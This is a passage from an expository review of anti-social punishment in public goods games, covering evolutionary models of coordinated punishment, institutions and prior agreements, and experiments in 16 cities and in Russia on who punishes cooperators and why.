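Second-order free riders, who contribute when they see enough signals but never punish, do less damage here than in most models. They replace the players who start by defecting but not the punishers, who still benefit in groups that would have too few punishers without them. The population settles into a mixture with about as many punishers as before. Signalling must reduce a player's payoff enough that nobody gains by signalling and then leaving the punishing to others.

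According to Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, coordination also keeps punishment from destroying more than it creates, so average payoffs are higher with punishers than without them. However, in an experiment reported in *Coordinated and uncoordinated punishment in a team investment game* (Calabuig, Jiménez-Jiménez, Olcina and colleagues, 2024), the gains from coordination were used up. Two investors put money into a joint project, and a third player decided how much to return. Investment and returns were higher when the investors coordinated their punishment, but the investors also punished more often, which offset the gains. The results suggest that total earnings would have been highest if the investors could not punish.

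### When anti-social punishers coordinate too

Only contributors can punish in the 2010 model. McCabe and Rand (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, gave defectors the same ability to coordinate punishment. Coordinated pro-social punishers could still invade a population of non-punishing defectors, but not one of coordinated anti-social punishers. McCabe and Rand therefore question whether coordinated punishment played a central role in the evolution of human cooperation.

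The falling cost of joint punishment probably makes matters worse for the newcomers, because coordination favours the larger side and players who have just begun to spread are on the smaller one. Suppose four pro-social punishers meet 14 anti-social punishers, and both sides have the costs in the example above. Each of the four pays about 1.3C to punish the 14, while each of the 14 pays only 0.03C to punish the four.

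Whether anti-social punishers block cooperation permanently or only for a while could depend on whether signalling reduces their payoff when there is nobody to punish. In a population made up of them, nobody contributes, so they have no targets. If signalling still reduced their payoff by 1.5C whenever a group formed, non-punishing defectors would do better and replace them, and coordinated pro-social punishers could then invade. If signalling did not reduce their payoff until contributors appeared, only chance would remove them.

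### Institutions that players cannot observe

*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) replaced the signals with institutions. Before the public goods game, each player can fund an institution that punishes defectors, one that punishes cooperators, both or neither. Supporting an institution costs γ, and each supporter adds P to the fine that every target pays. One supporter is enough to establish an institution.

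A player also decides whether to contribute in each of four situations: when there is no institution, only the pro-social one, only the anti-social one, or both. There are 2⁴ = 16 such plans and four choices about funding, which makes 64 strategies, and opting out is the 65th.

If players cannot observe the institutions before they contribute, they can only contribute always or never, and nine strategies remain. The main example has groups of five in a population of 50, with B = 3, C = 1, γ = 0.7 and P = 1.5, and a loner earns 1. Each contribution benefits only the other members of the group, so each player earns B − C = 2 if everyone contributes and nobody funds an institution.

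In these simulations, making the anti-social institution available lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points, while defectors gained about 4 points and loners 2. The population still cycled from cooperators to defectors to loners, but supporters of the anti-social institution could also displace cooperators. Supporters pay a fee of 0.7 that ordinary defectors do not, but if they make up a share x of the population, their fines reduce each cooperator's payoff by 6x on average. Above a share of about 12%, their lead over cooperators is therefore larger than an ordinary defector's would be without the fines. After the cooperators have gone, ordinary defectors, who do not pay the fee, replace the supporters.

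García and Traulsen call this effect a collapse of the public good, which is too strong for a change of 6 points. Cooperation was unstable in this version even without the anti-social institution, because cooperators who pay no fee replace supporters of the pro-social institution, and defectors can then invade. Anti-social punishment therefore had less cooperation to reduce than in Rand and Nowak's model, where allowing it lowered cooperation from 87% to 34%.

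### A few supporters and many opportunists

When players can see which institutions exist, the population instead settles into a stable mixture of supporters and opportunists. Supporters fund the pro-social institution and contribute when it exists. Opportunists fund nothing, contribute when the pro-social institution exists and defect when there is no institution.

A group with at least one supporter has an institution, so everyone in it contributes. A supporter always earns B − C − γ. An opportunist earns B − C if at least one of the other n − 1 members is a supporter, and nothing otherwise. If opportunists make up a share x of a large population, the chance that all n − 1 companions are opportunists is x^(n−1). The two types earn the same when

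B − C − γ = (B − C)(1 − x^(n−1)).

Solving for x gives the share of opportunists in the mixture:

x = (γ/(B − C))^(1/(n−1)).

With the values above, γ/(B − C) is 0.35, and its fourth root is about 0.77. The population is therefore 77% opportunists and 23% supporters, and both earn 1.3. An institution exists unless all five members are opportunists, so about 73% of games (1 − 0.77⁵) have one.

Selection restores this mixture after a disturbance. If opportunists rise to 90%, so many of their groups lack an institution that they earn only about 0.7. If they fall to 50%, they earn almost 1.9 and become more common again. In the simulations with all 65 strategies, the population spent most of its time in mixtures like this.

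Supporters need no minimum share to spread among opportunists, because opportunists contribute as soon as an institution appears. A single supporter makes its whole group contribute and earns 1.3, while nearly all the opportunists earn nothing. Against defectors who ignore the institution, supporters would need to make up about 28% of a large population, since contributing and funding the institution lowers a supporter's payoff by 1.7, while a defector loses 6 times the supporters' share of the population.

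Opportunists can also become common by chance in a population of defectors, because without institutions they defect like everyone else and are at no disadvantage. Once they are common, supporters can invade. Cooperation can therefore arise in a compulsory game, without loners to displace the defectors first.

The formula also shows what happens in larger groups.

| Group size | Supporters | Games with an institution |
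|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 73% |
| 20 | 5% | 67% |
| 50 | 2% | 66% |

As groups grow, the share of supporters falls steeply but cooperation hardly does, because about one supporter per group is enough. This assumes that one player can fund an institution for 50 people at the same fee as for five. If an institution needs two supporters, the mixture in groups of five contains about 43% supporters, and the institution exists in 72% of games. A rare supporter still risks nothing, because the fee is due only if there are enough supporters to establish the institution. In the model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, by contrast, signaling lowers a punisher's payoff whether or not anyone joins in.

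### Why an anti-social institution cannot enter

In a mixture of supporters and opportunists, newcomers who contribute even without an institution lose C in groups where nobody else contributes. Newcomers who defect even when there is a pro-social institution save C but pay a fine of at least P, which is more than C.

A supporter of the anti-social institution also defects, and pays the fee. In a group with one supporter of the pro-social institution, this newcomer earns at most B − γ − P, and only if everyone else still contributes. The established players earn B − C − γ. Since P is larger than C, the newcomer earns less (0.8 compared with 1.3 in the example).

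In groups without a supporter of the pro-social institution, opportunists usually defect too, so the newcomer gains nothing. The model also includes an unusual type of opportunist who contributes when only the anti-social institution exists. Even if all opportunists were of this type and contributed in every group the newcomer joined, the newcomer would average only about 0.9 after fines.

The rules set the same fees and fines for both institutions, but supporters fare differently when players obey each institution. A pro-social institution makes opportunists contribute, and its supporters share the benefits. If players instead contributed unless an anti-social institution existed, a supporter of that institution would pay a fee to stop their own companions from contributing.

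### What players must see, and who pays for it

In this model, the institution solves the problem of anti-social punishment only because players can observe it before they act and enough of them respond. Ishikawa and Fontanari studied an institution whose existence does not lead players to change strategy within a game. It fines defectors, and it imposes a smaller fine on contributors who do not fund it. It requires a minimum number of funders, who share its cost once that number is reached. Even though defectors cannot punish contributors, universal defection is always stable, and funders must exceed a threshold share.

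For example, suppose that a very large group needs a quarter of its members as funders. Contributing costs 1, defectors pay a fine of 1.5, and each funder pays 0.7 until the minimum is reached. After that, each pays 0.7 × 0.25/z, where z is the share of funders. Funders then do better than defectors if

1 + 0.175/z < 1.5,

so they need more than 35% of the population. If they did not share the cost, contributing and funding would always cost 1.7, and they would do worse than defectors at any share. Sharing the cost helps an institution that already has many funders, but it does not get one started.

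In García and Traulsen's main model, the supporters' fee covers making the institution visible, and opportunists learn about it for free. Suppose instead that opportunists had to pay for this information, while supporters, who can contribute every time without it, did not. With the values above, a player who always contributed without buying the information would do better than the others once it cost more than about 0.23, a third of the supporters' fee. Defectors can exploit unconditional contributors, so expensive information could undermine the mixture.

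The information must also be correct. García and Traulsen assume that an institution works as intended once it exists, and mention corruption as one way it could fail. If an institution looked real but never fined anybody, opportunists would contribute at first because of it, but they would do worse than players who ignored it.

### Punishment funds as public goods

In Salahshour's model, cooperators and defectors each have a fund for punishing the other side, and players do not have to observe anything before they act. Each fund is itself a public good that multiplies the payments and divides the total among its targets, so each target loses less when there are more of them. Punishing through the funds requires identifying both who contributed and who paid in, and the funds' members bear the cost.

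The two funds follow the same rules, yet pro-social punishers can win from equal starting shares when the return from contributions is high enough. Judging by the payoff formulas, this advantage also seems to depend on how payoffs translate into offspring.

In one example, half the population are pro-social punishers and half are anti-social punishers, and they play in random groups of nine. Contributing costs 1 and paying into a punishment fund costs 1. Both multipliers are 5, and each fund reserves half its money for punishing players on its own side who did not pay in. Punishment does the same average harm to both sides. A contributor gets back only 5/9 of their own contribution, so pro-social punishers earn about 0.44 less on average. If offspring were proportional to payoff, as in the model of Powers and colleagues, anti-social punishers would spread.

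In Salahshour's model, the number of offspring instead increases exponentially with payoff, so groups with exceptionally high payoffs produce far more offspring than ordinary ones. A pro-social punisher whose companions are all pro-social punishers earns 3, and one with a single anti-social companion still earns about 2.1. An anti-social punisher never earns more than about −0.6, because groups with many contributors also have many players who punish defectors. Averaged over all groups, pro-social punishers have about 2.6 times as many offspring as anti-social punishers, despite their lower average payoff. If the multiplier on contributions is 2 instead of 5, payoffs in the good groups are lower and anti-social punishers have more offspring.

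The symmetry therefore breaks because contributors do best in groups where they are also safest from punishment, and the exponential rule gives those groups extra weight. If payoffs only slightly affected reproduction, the rule would be nearly proportional and this advantage would mostly disappear.

Pro-social punishers do not win from every starting population. Whenever the multiplier is below the group size, a population made up almost entirely of any one of three types is stable: non-punishing defectors, anti-social punishers or pro-social punishers. When the strategies start with equal shares, the outcome also depends on the cost of paying into a fund. Anti-social punishers won when this cost was very low, and neither kind of punisher survived when it was very high. Pro-social punishers did best when it was about the same as the cost of contributing.

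In a second version, a fund with nobody to punish multiplied its money and returned it to those who had paid in. Punishment could then evolve even if the funds spent nothing on second-order free riders, but anti-social punishers received this reward too. Pro-social punishers still needed a high enough return from contributions to win, and the return they needed rose when funds spent more on second-order free riders.

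### Agreements before the game

An agreement can separate the two kinds of punishment more directly, by making people liable only for breaking a promise they accepted. Han (2016), in *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments*, studied this in a two-player prisoner's dilemma instead of a public goods game. In the main example, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 4. A proposer pays 1 to offer an agreement that both will cooperate. If the partner declines, they do not play. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer 3 in compensation. Players who meet without an agreement can punish each other in the usual way, with K = 1 and P = 3.

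Han calculated how often players cooperated in 10,000 randomly chosen sets of parameters.

| Available options | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Punishment only | 8% |
| Agreements only | 41% |
| Both | 65% |

In the main example, agreements help by letting proposers spread among anti-social punishers. Anti-social punishers earn nothing among themselves, and a proposer whose offers they decline also earns nothing, but two proposers who meet split the cost of the agreement and earn 2.5 each. Pro-social punishers then replace the proposers because they accept agreements without paying to arrange any, and earn 3 with proposers and with each other. In the long run, 66% of the population were pro-social punishers and 12% were proposers.

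Even with agreements, pro-social punishers still need more than 5/8 of the population to have the advantage over anti-social punishers, the value given by the large-group formula (C + P + K)/(2(P + K)) for these parameters. Proposers let the population bypass this threshold, much as loners do in optional games. Anti-social punishers cannot stop proposers, because a proposer either avoids playing with them or has an agreement that makes them liable if they defect.

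Han's proposers, like the loners in García and Traulsen's 2012 model, depend on being exempt from punishment. If anti-social punishers could harm a proposer after declining its offer, a rare proposer would lose 3 in almost every encounter and could not spread. The model rules this out, although people could plausibly punish someone for proposing an agreement they dislike.

Proposers pay to arrange agreements, but nobody pays to enforce them. When a partner accepts and then defects, the proposer ends up with a payoff of 1 after receiving compensation. If collecting the compensation cost more than 1, proposers would earn less with such partners than those partners earn with each other. Han suggests that contracts, pledges, emotions or reputation could enforce agreements, so the approach does not generally require players to know each other's past behaviour. But someone has to establish that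 a player broke an agreement. If a court does this, people must fund it, and the court is another public good.

Agreements are also harder to arrange in larger groups. Two players can go their separate ways if one declines. When one member of a group of 20 declines, the other 19 have to exclude that person from the good, give up the project or contribute anyway. The two-player model does not show which of these would let cooperation spread.

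## Who punishes cooperators in experiments, and why

In most of the models, anti-social punishers do slightly worse than defectors who leave the punishing to others. They are present because theorists put them in the starting population or because mutation keeps producing them. Bryson and colleagues found no conditions under which anti-social punishment evolved against the other strategies unless punishing benefited the punisher. Yet real people do punish cooperators, and they do so much more in some places than in others.

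### Experiments in 16 cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were similar in age and social background, and most did not know each other. They played in groups of four, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group gained 0.6 overall. Groups kept the same members for ten rounds, and the students played both with and without punishment.

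In the games with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could assign up to ten deduction points to each. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Players did not learn who had punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. This is broader than the definition in the models, where antisocial punishers contribute nothing. A student who contributes 15 tokens and punishes someone who also contributed 15 counts as an antisocial punisher in the experiment, but matches none of Powers and colleagues' four strategies.

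Punishment of low contributors differed only modestly between cities, but punishment of equal or higher contributors was rare in some cities and as harsh as the punishment of low contributors in others. The table lists ten of the cities, from least to most anti-social punishment.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
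| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, although the evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. The more students in a city punished equal or higher contributors, the less punishment helped.

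Without punishment, students in Muscat and Samara, where anti-social punishment was more common than in Boston, contributed slightly more than students in Boston. When everyone could punish, they contributed much less, so the difference was not simply that they were less willing to contribute.

The pattern also holds among groups in the same city. Herrmann and colleagues compared groups with equal first-round contributions and equal punishment of low contributors. Each additional point of anti-social punishment was associated with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds. Groups also tended to stay at the high or low contribution levels they started with. More than one stable state in the game would produce this persistence, but so could lasting differences between the people in the groups.

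Anti-social punishment, the punishment of people who contributed at least as much as the punisher, was heavier among students in countries where civic norms or the rule of law were weak. Surveys measured civic norms by how strongly residents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and an index measured the rule of law by confidence in contracts, police and courts. Students punished low contributors more heavily in countries with strong civic norms.

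These links are less certain than the thousands of punishment decisions suggest. The 16 cities are in only 15 countries, and everyone in a country has the same score, but the statistical tests treat each group of four as a separate observation. Many national characteristics are also correlated with each other. Anti-social punishment was more common in collectivist societies as well, and the economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of it to democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China does not fit Gintis's account, since students in Chengdu punished cooperators relatively little.

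### Retaliation against punishers

Revenge is an obvious explanation for punishing cooperators, because cooperators do much of the punishing. Herrmann and colleagues found that students who received more punishment in one round did more anti-social punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities, weak in two and not significant in the other seven. The students did not know who had punished them, so they could only guess that it was the high contributors.

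Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, made revenge easier by telling players who had punished them after the usual punishment stage and letting them punish those people in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

An earlier draft, Nikiforakis's *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports that in groups of four that changed members every round, players retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. Just over half of these retaliations used as many points as the player had received, and 13% used more.

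Average contributions probably rose by about 1.4 tokens, from 3.6 to 5.0 out of 20, when punishment and retaliation became possible. The draft gives the second average as 3.8, but its averages for the three equally large sessions are 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8, which implies an overall average of about 5.0. An increase of 1.4 tokens would still be less than half the increase of 3.5 in a comparison session without retaliation, although that session had only 12 participants.

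This kind of retaliation protects free riders by deterring punishers, as in the models of Wolff and of Janssen and Bushman. It gives nobody a reason to harm a cooperator who has never punished anyone.

### Unprovoked punishment

Rand and Nowak re-analysed the first round of the 16-city experiment, before anyone had been punished. In 11 cities, students were significantly more likely to punish someone who had contributed less than they had than someone who had contributed as much or more. In the other five (Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk, Samara, Minsk and Muscat), there was no significant difference.

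In Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk and Samara, the odds of punishing an equal or higher contributor were about half to two thirds of the odds of punishing a lower one, but the differences narrowly missed significance. In Minsk the odds were about the same, and in Muscat they were somewhat higher for equal or higher contributors. Rand and Nowak conclude that the two kinds of punishment were equally common in all five cities, which is too strong for the first three. In Boston, the odds of punishing an equal or higher contributor were less than a fiftieth of the odds of punishing a lower one.

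Low contributors did more of this first-round punishment. For each additional token a student contributed, the odds of punishing an equal or higher contributor fell by about 9%. A student who contributed nothing therefore had about seven times the odds of one who contributed everything. So although the experimental definition is broad, much of the behaviour it captures resembles that of the models' anti-social punishers.

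The students knew that nine more rounds would follow, so some may have hoped to influence the others. Gächter and Herrmann (2011), in *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished*, report experiments in Russia that avoided this complication. The 566 participants came from cities and villages and from two age groups, averaging about 20 and 44 years old. Each person played once with punishment and once without, in the same group of three. The order varied, and participants did not know during the first game that a second would follow. Each contributed token paid 0.5 tokens to every group member, and punishment again cost one token for every three it took away.

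An earlier version, Gächter and Herrmann's *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite* (2006), gives the details. Older city residents spent 78% as much on punishing an equal or higher contributor as on punishing a lower one. The figure was 70% for young villagers, 39% for young city residents and 35% for older villagers. In a similar earlier experiment with students in Zurich, it was 23%.

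We can use these averages to estimate how much punishment encouraged people to contribute. The table shows the average number of tokens a player would lose to punishment by contributing less than both other group members, and by contributing at least as much as both. The last column shows the average contribution in each game by people who played that game first.

| Participants | Loss if contributing less | Loss if contributing as much or more | Contributions without and with punishment |
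|---|---|---|---|
| Older city residents | 9.2 | 7.2 | 10.7 → 9.0 |
| Young villagers | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.1 → 9.8 |
| Young city residents | 9.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 → 8.8 |
| Older villagers | 13.6 | 4.7 | 10.5 → 11.5 |

Each extra token contributed cost a player half a token. An older city resident who raised their contribution to match the other two group members would save about 2 tokens in punishment, enough to cover the cost of contributing only about 4 more. An older villager would save about 9 tokens, enough to cover about 18 more. As in the models, the incentive to contribute depends on the difference between punishment of defectors and punishment of cooperators. Contributions were lower with punishment than without it in the two populations where this difference was small, and higher in the two where it was large, but none of the four changes was significant at the usual 5% level.

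Participants also earned between 29% and 45% less in the game with punishment than in the game without it, compared with 14% less in Zurich.

Wolff's model leaves out unprovoked punishment, but the Russian results suggest that this is not safe for all populations. A low contributor might still punish cooperators in a single round because they expect to be punished. People who contributed as much as their target had less reason to expect this, yet older city residents in this position spent more than one token, on average, on punishing their target.

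### Evidence from other experiments

The review article *Punishment* describes a meta-analysis of experiments in 18 societies, which found that punishment increased cooperation more in wealthy societies with high trust. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if punishment worked. Most studies with a positive result did not allow retaliation. The literature may therefore overstate how much punishment helps.

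In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (2016), people in the United States and India played a two-player game in which one player could steal from the other. Participants in India were about ten times as likely as those in the United States to punish a partner who had not stolen. This game is quite different from a public goods game, so the result suggests that the differences between societies are not limited to one experimental design.

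Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, replicated the harmful effect of anti-social punishment in Southern Europe with an ordinary linear public goods game. In a second game, where the lowest contribution determined what everyone received, participants punished less, and punishment substantially increased contributions. The harm thus depends on the type of public good as well as on the society.

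The 2023 study of Italian towns also linked the punishment of high contributors to low contributors. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) used a two-player prisoner's dilemma to test how the level of cooperation affects punishment. Punishment of cooperators became more common when more players cooperated. This is the opposite of the correlation across societies, where punishment of cooperators is most common when cooperation is low.

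The two findings are compatible if anti-social punishment causes low cooperation and not the other way round. However, in the 16-city experiment, students in cities with more anti-social punishment contributed less in the first round of the game with punishment, before anyone had punished them. They may have expected such punishment because of their experience outside the laboratory. Neither recent experiment covers enough societies to show whether the 2008 pattern still holds.

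### Competition, resentment and local norms

Some people may punish to get ahead of others. In the 16-city experiment, a player who spent one token on punishment gained two tokens on the target but fell one token behind each of the other two members. The punisher's position relative to the group's average did not change, so this motive makes sense only for someone who wants to beat a particular rival. Even then, the richest members are usually free riders, so a low contributor who punishes a high contributor is extending an existing lead.

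Bryson and colleagues emphasise social status. They suggest that all costly punishment is a form of aggression, which can make others less willing to challenge the punisher. In their view, people hold back from attacking cooperators they see as members of their own group, and societies differ in whether people see strangers at a university as part of that group.

In simulations where punishing brought a small benefit, anti-social punishers had the advantage when groups re-formed every generation, but cooperative strategies won when groups stayed together for 30 generations. Status can therefore explain why people punish, but whether they punish cooperators or defectors depends on how groups compete.

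Evidence from the 16 cities partly supports the idea about group membership. Bryson and colleagues found less anti-social punishment in cities where more students contributed everything in the first round of their first game without punishment (correlation −0.62). The share who contributed nothing was not clearly related to anti-social punishment. Anti-social punishment was also less common in groups with a full contributor, perhaps because others took full contributions as a sign of belonging. But players were anonymous and could not gain status in the experiment, so the explanation works only if they brought habits from situations where others can see who punishes.

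Low contributors might also punish cooperators because they resent being made to look bad, but the evidence, including the effect of full contributors, counts against this as a general explanation. Older city residents in Russia seem to fit it, since they spent almost two tokens punishing people who had contributed at least 11 tokens more than they had. But when Gächter and Herrmann controlled for each member's contribution, they found that exceeding the punisher's contribution by a wider margin did not attract more punishment in any of the four populations. In most of the 16 cities, anti-social punishment also became milder as the target's contribution rose.

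The milder punishment of the highest contributors suggests that some punishers may want their targets to contribute even more, but if so, they mostly fail. Bryson and colleagues, summarising an analysis led by Sylwester, report that almost 80% of players who received no punishment contributed the same amount in the next round. After anti-social punishment, only about 40% did, but the others were about as likely to contribute less as more. Players punished by higher contributors were much more likely to increase their contributions than to reduce them.

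People may also punish cooperators to enforce a local norm. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that contributing made both the contributor and the group poorer. Participants still contributed more when they could punish each other. In a second experiment, most people considered it socially inappropriate not to contribute, even though not contributing was better for everyone. The result illustrates Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can stabilise "anything else". It shows that people enforce harmful norms, but because the norm here was to contribute, it is not direct evidence of a norm against contributing.

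The simplest such norm would be to do what most others do. People would then punish cooperators mainly where cooperation is rare. The 2024 experiment found the reverse in two-player games, though according to its discussion section, larger groups may create more pressure to conform.

A norm could also come from political history. In the essay *Anti-social Punishment*, a writer from Slovakia recalls that people under communism despised anyone who reported theft from the state. This would explain hostility towards punishers better than hostility towards contributors. The Russian experiments allow a rough test, because the older participants grew up under communism and the younger ones mostly did not. Older people spent relatively more on punishing cooperators in the cities, but younger people did in the villages, so a communist upbringing alone does not explain the differences.

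In Russia, people with more education and members of voluntary organisations were more likely to punish anti-socially, that is, to punish people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Anti-social punishment may therefore be more common in a society with weak civic norms even if the least civic-minded people are not the ones doing it.

Rand and Nowak offer a different explanation for the link with the rule of law. Corruption makes public projects more expensive, which lowers the return on contributions. In their model, a low return leads to less cooperation and more anti-social punishment, and people may bring these habits to the laboratory. Unreliable punishment might matter too. In the online experiments of *The cost of noise* (2022), making the effects of punishment uncertain led people to punish cooperators more, and the extra punishment did not increase contributions.

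### Punishing unconditional cooperators

According to *The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment*, punishing cooperators can help cooperation when the punishers are conditional cooperators, who contribute only if others do, and their targets contribute regardless. This is likely because unconditional cooperators keep free riding profitable. If they withheld contributions from free riders, free riders would have more reason to contribute.

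Such punishers contribute themselves, so they are not the anti-social punishers in the models. But they would count as anti-social in the 16-city experiment if their target contributed as much as they did. They were probably a minority there, because low contributors did more of the punishing and groups with more anti-social punishment contributed less.

### How well the models' assumptions fit

Powers and colleagues start their main simulations with equal shares of four strategies, but real populations are not split so evenly. In the 16 cities, an average of 20% of students contributed everything in their first round without punishment, 10% contributed nothing, and most contributed something in between. This difference weakens the results that depend on equal shares, such as the group-size limit of 9, more than it weakens the general claim that anti-social punishers make cooperation harder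 to reach.

The models also give both sides equal force, while people in most of the populations punished low contributors more. Suppose each anti-social punisher spends and inflicts only a fraction s of what a pro-social punisher does. In a large group, pro-social punishers then do better than anti-social punishers if their share exceeds

(C + K + sP)/((1 + s)(P + K)).

With the usual values, the threshold rises from 33% if s is zero to 58% if s is one. Using the spending ratios as rough estimates of s gives 43% for the students in Zurich and between 46% and 55% for the four Russian populations. Even fairly weak anti-social punishment therefore raises the threshold noticeably. The obstacle is smaller when cooperators are punished less strongly than defectors, but it disappears only in places like Boston, where people hardly punish cooperators at all.

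Fixed types describe people poorly over ten rounds, because people respond to punishment. In all but one of the 16 cities, low contributors tended to contribute more after someone punished them. This response was weaker where anti-social punishment was common, perhaps because contributing more no longer protected people from punishment. Anti-social punishment can thus make pro-social punishment less effective and also lower the payoff from contributing. But it does not reliably make its targets contribute less, so a model in which both kinds of punishment changed behaviour equally well would exaggerate the effect of anti-social punishment.

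A more serious problem is that experimenters usually set the ratio of punishment's harm to its cost at three, while anti-social punishers made a difference in the simulations of Powers and colleagues only from a ratio of about four. We cannot determine from the experiments what the ratio is outside the laboratory. In experiments where the same people play repeatedly, anti-social punishment can undermine contributions at a ratio of three, but this happens because people adjust their behaviour, which the simulations leave out.

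The models, like most of the experiments, use a linear public good. When the lowest contribution determines the outcome instead, Fatas and Mateu's results suggest that punishment can work despite anti-social punishers. This limits the models' scope without changing what they imply for linear goods.

These experiments do not test some of the models' most distinctive predictions. Powers and colleagues show that anti-social punishment can eliminate cooperation even when contributors get back more than they contribute, but in the experiments in the 16 cities and in Russia, contributors got back only 40% or 50% of each contribution. Successful groups also did not grow, send out more members or replace other groups. Rebers and Koopmans had groups compete, but the winning groups' behaviour could not spread, so their experiment could not show whether anti-social punishers would stop cooperation from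 spreading between groups.
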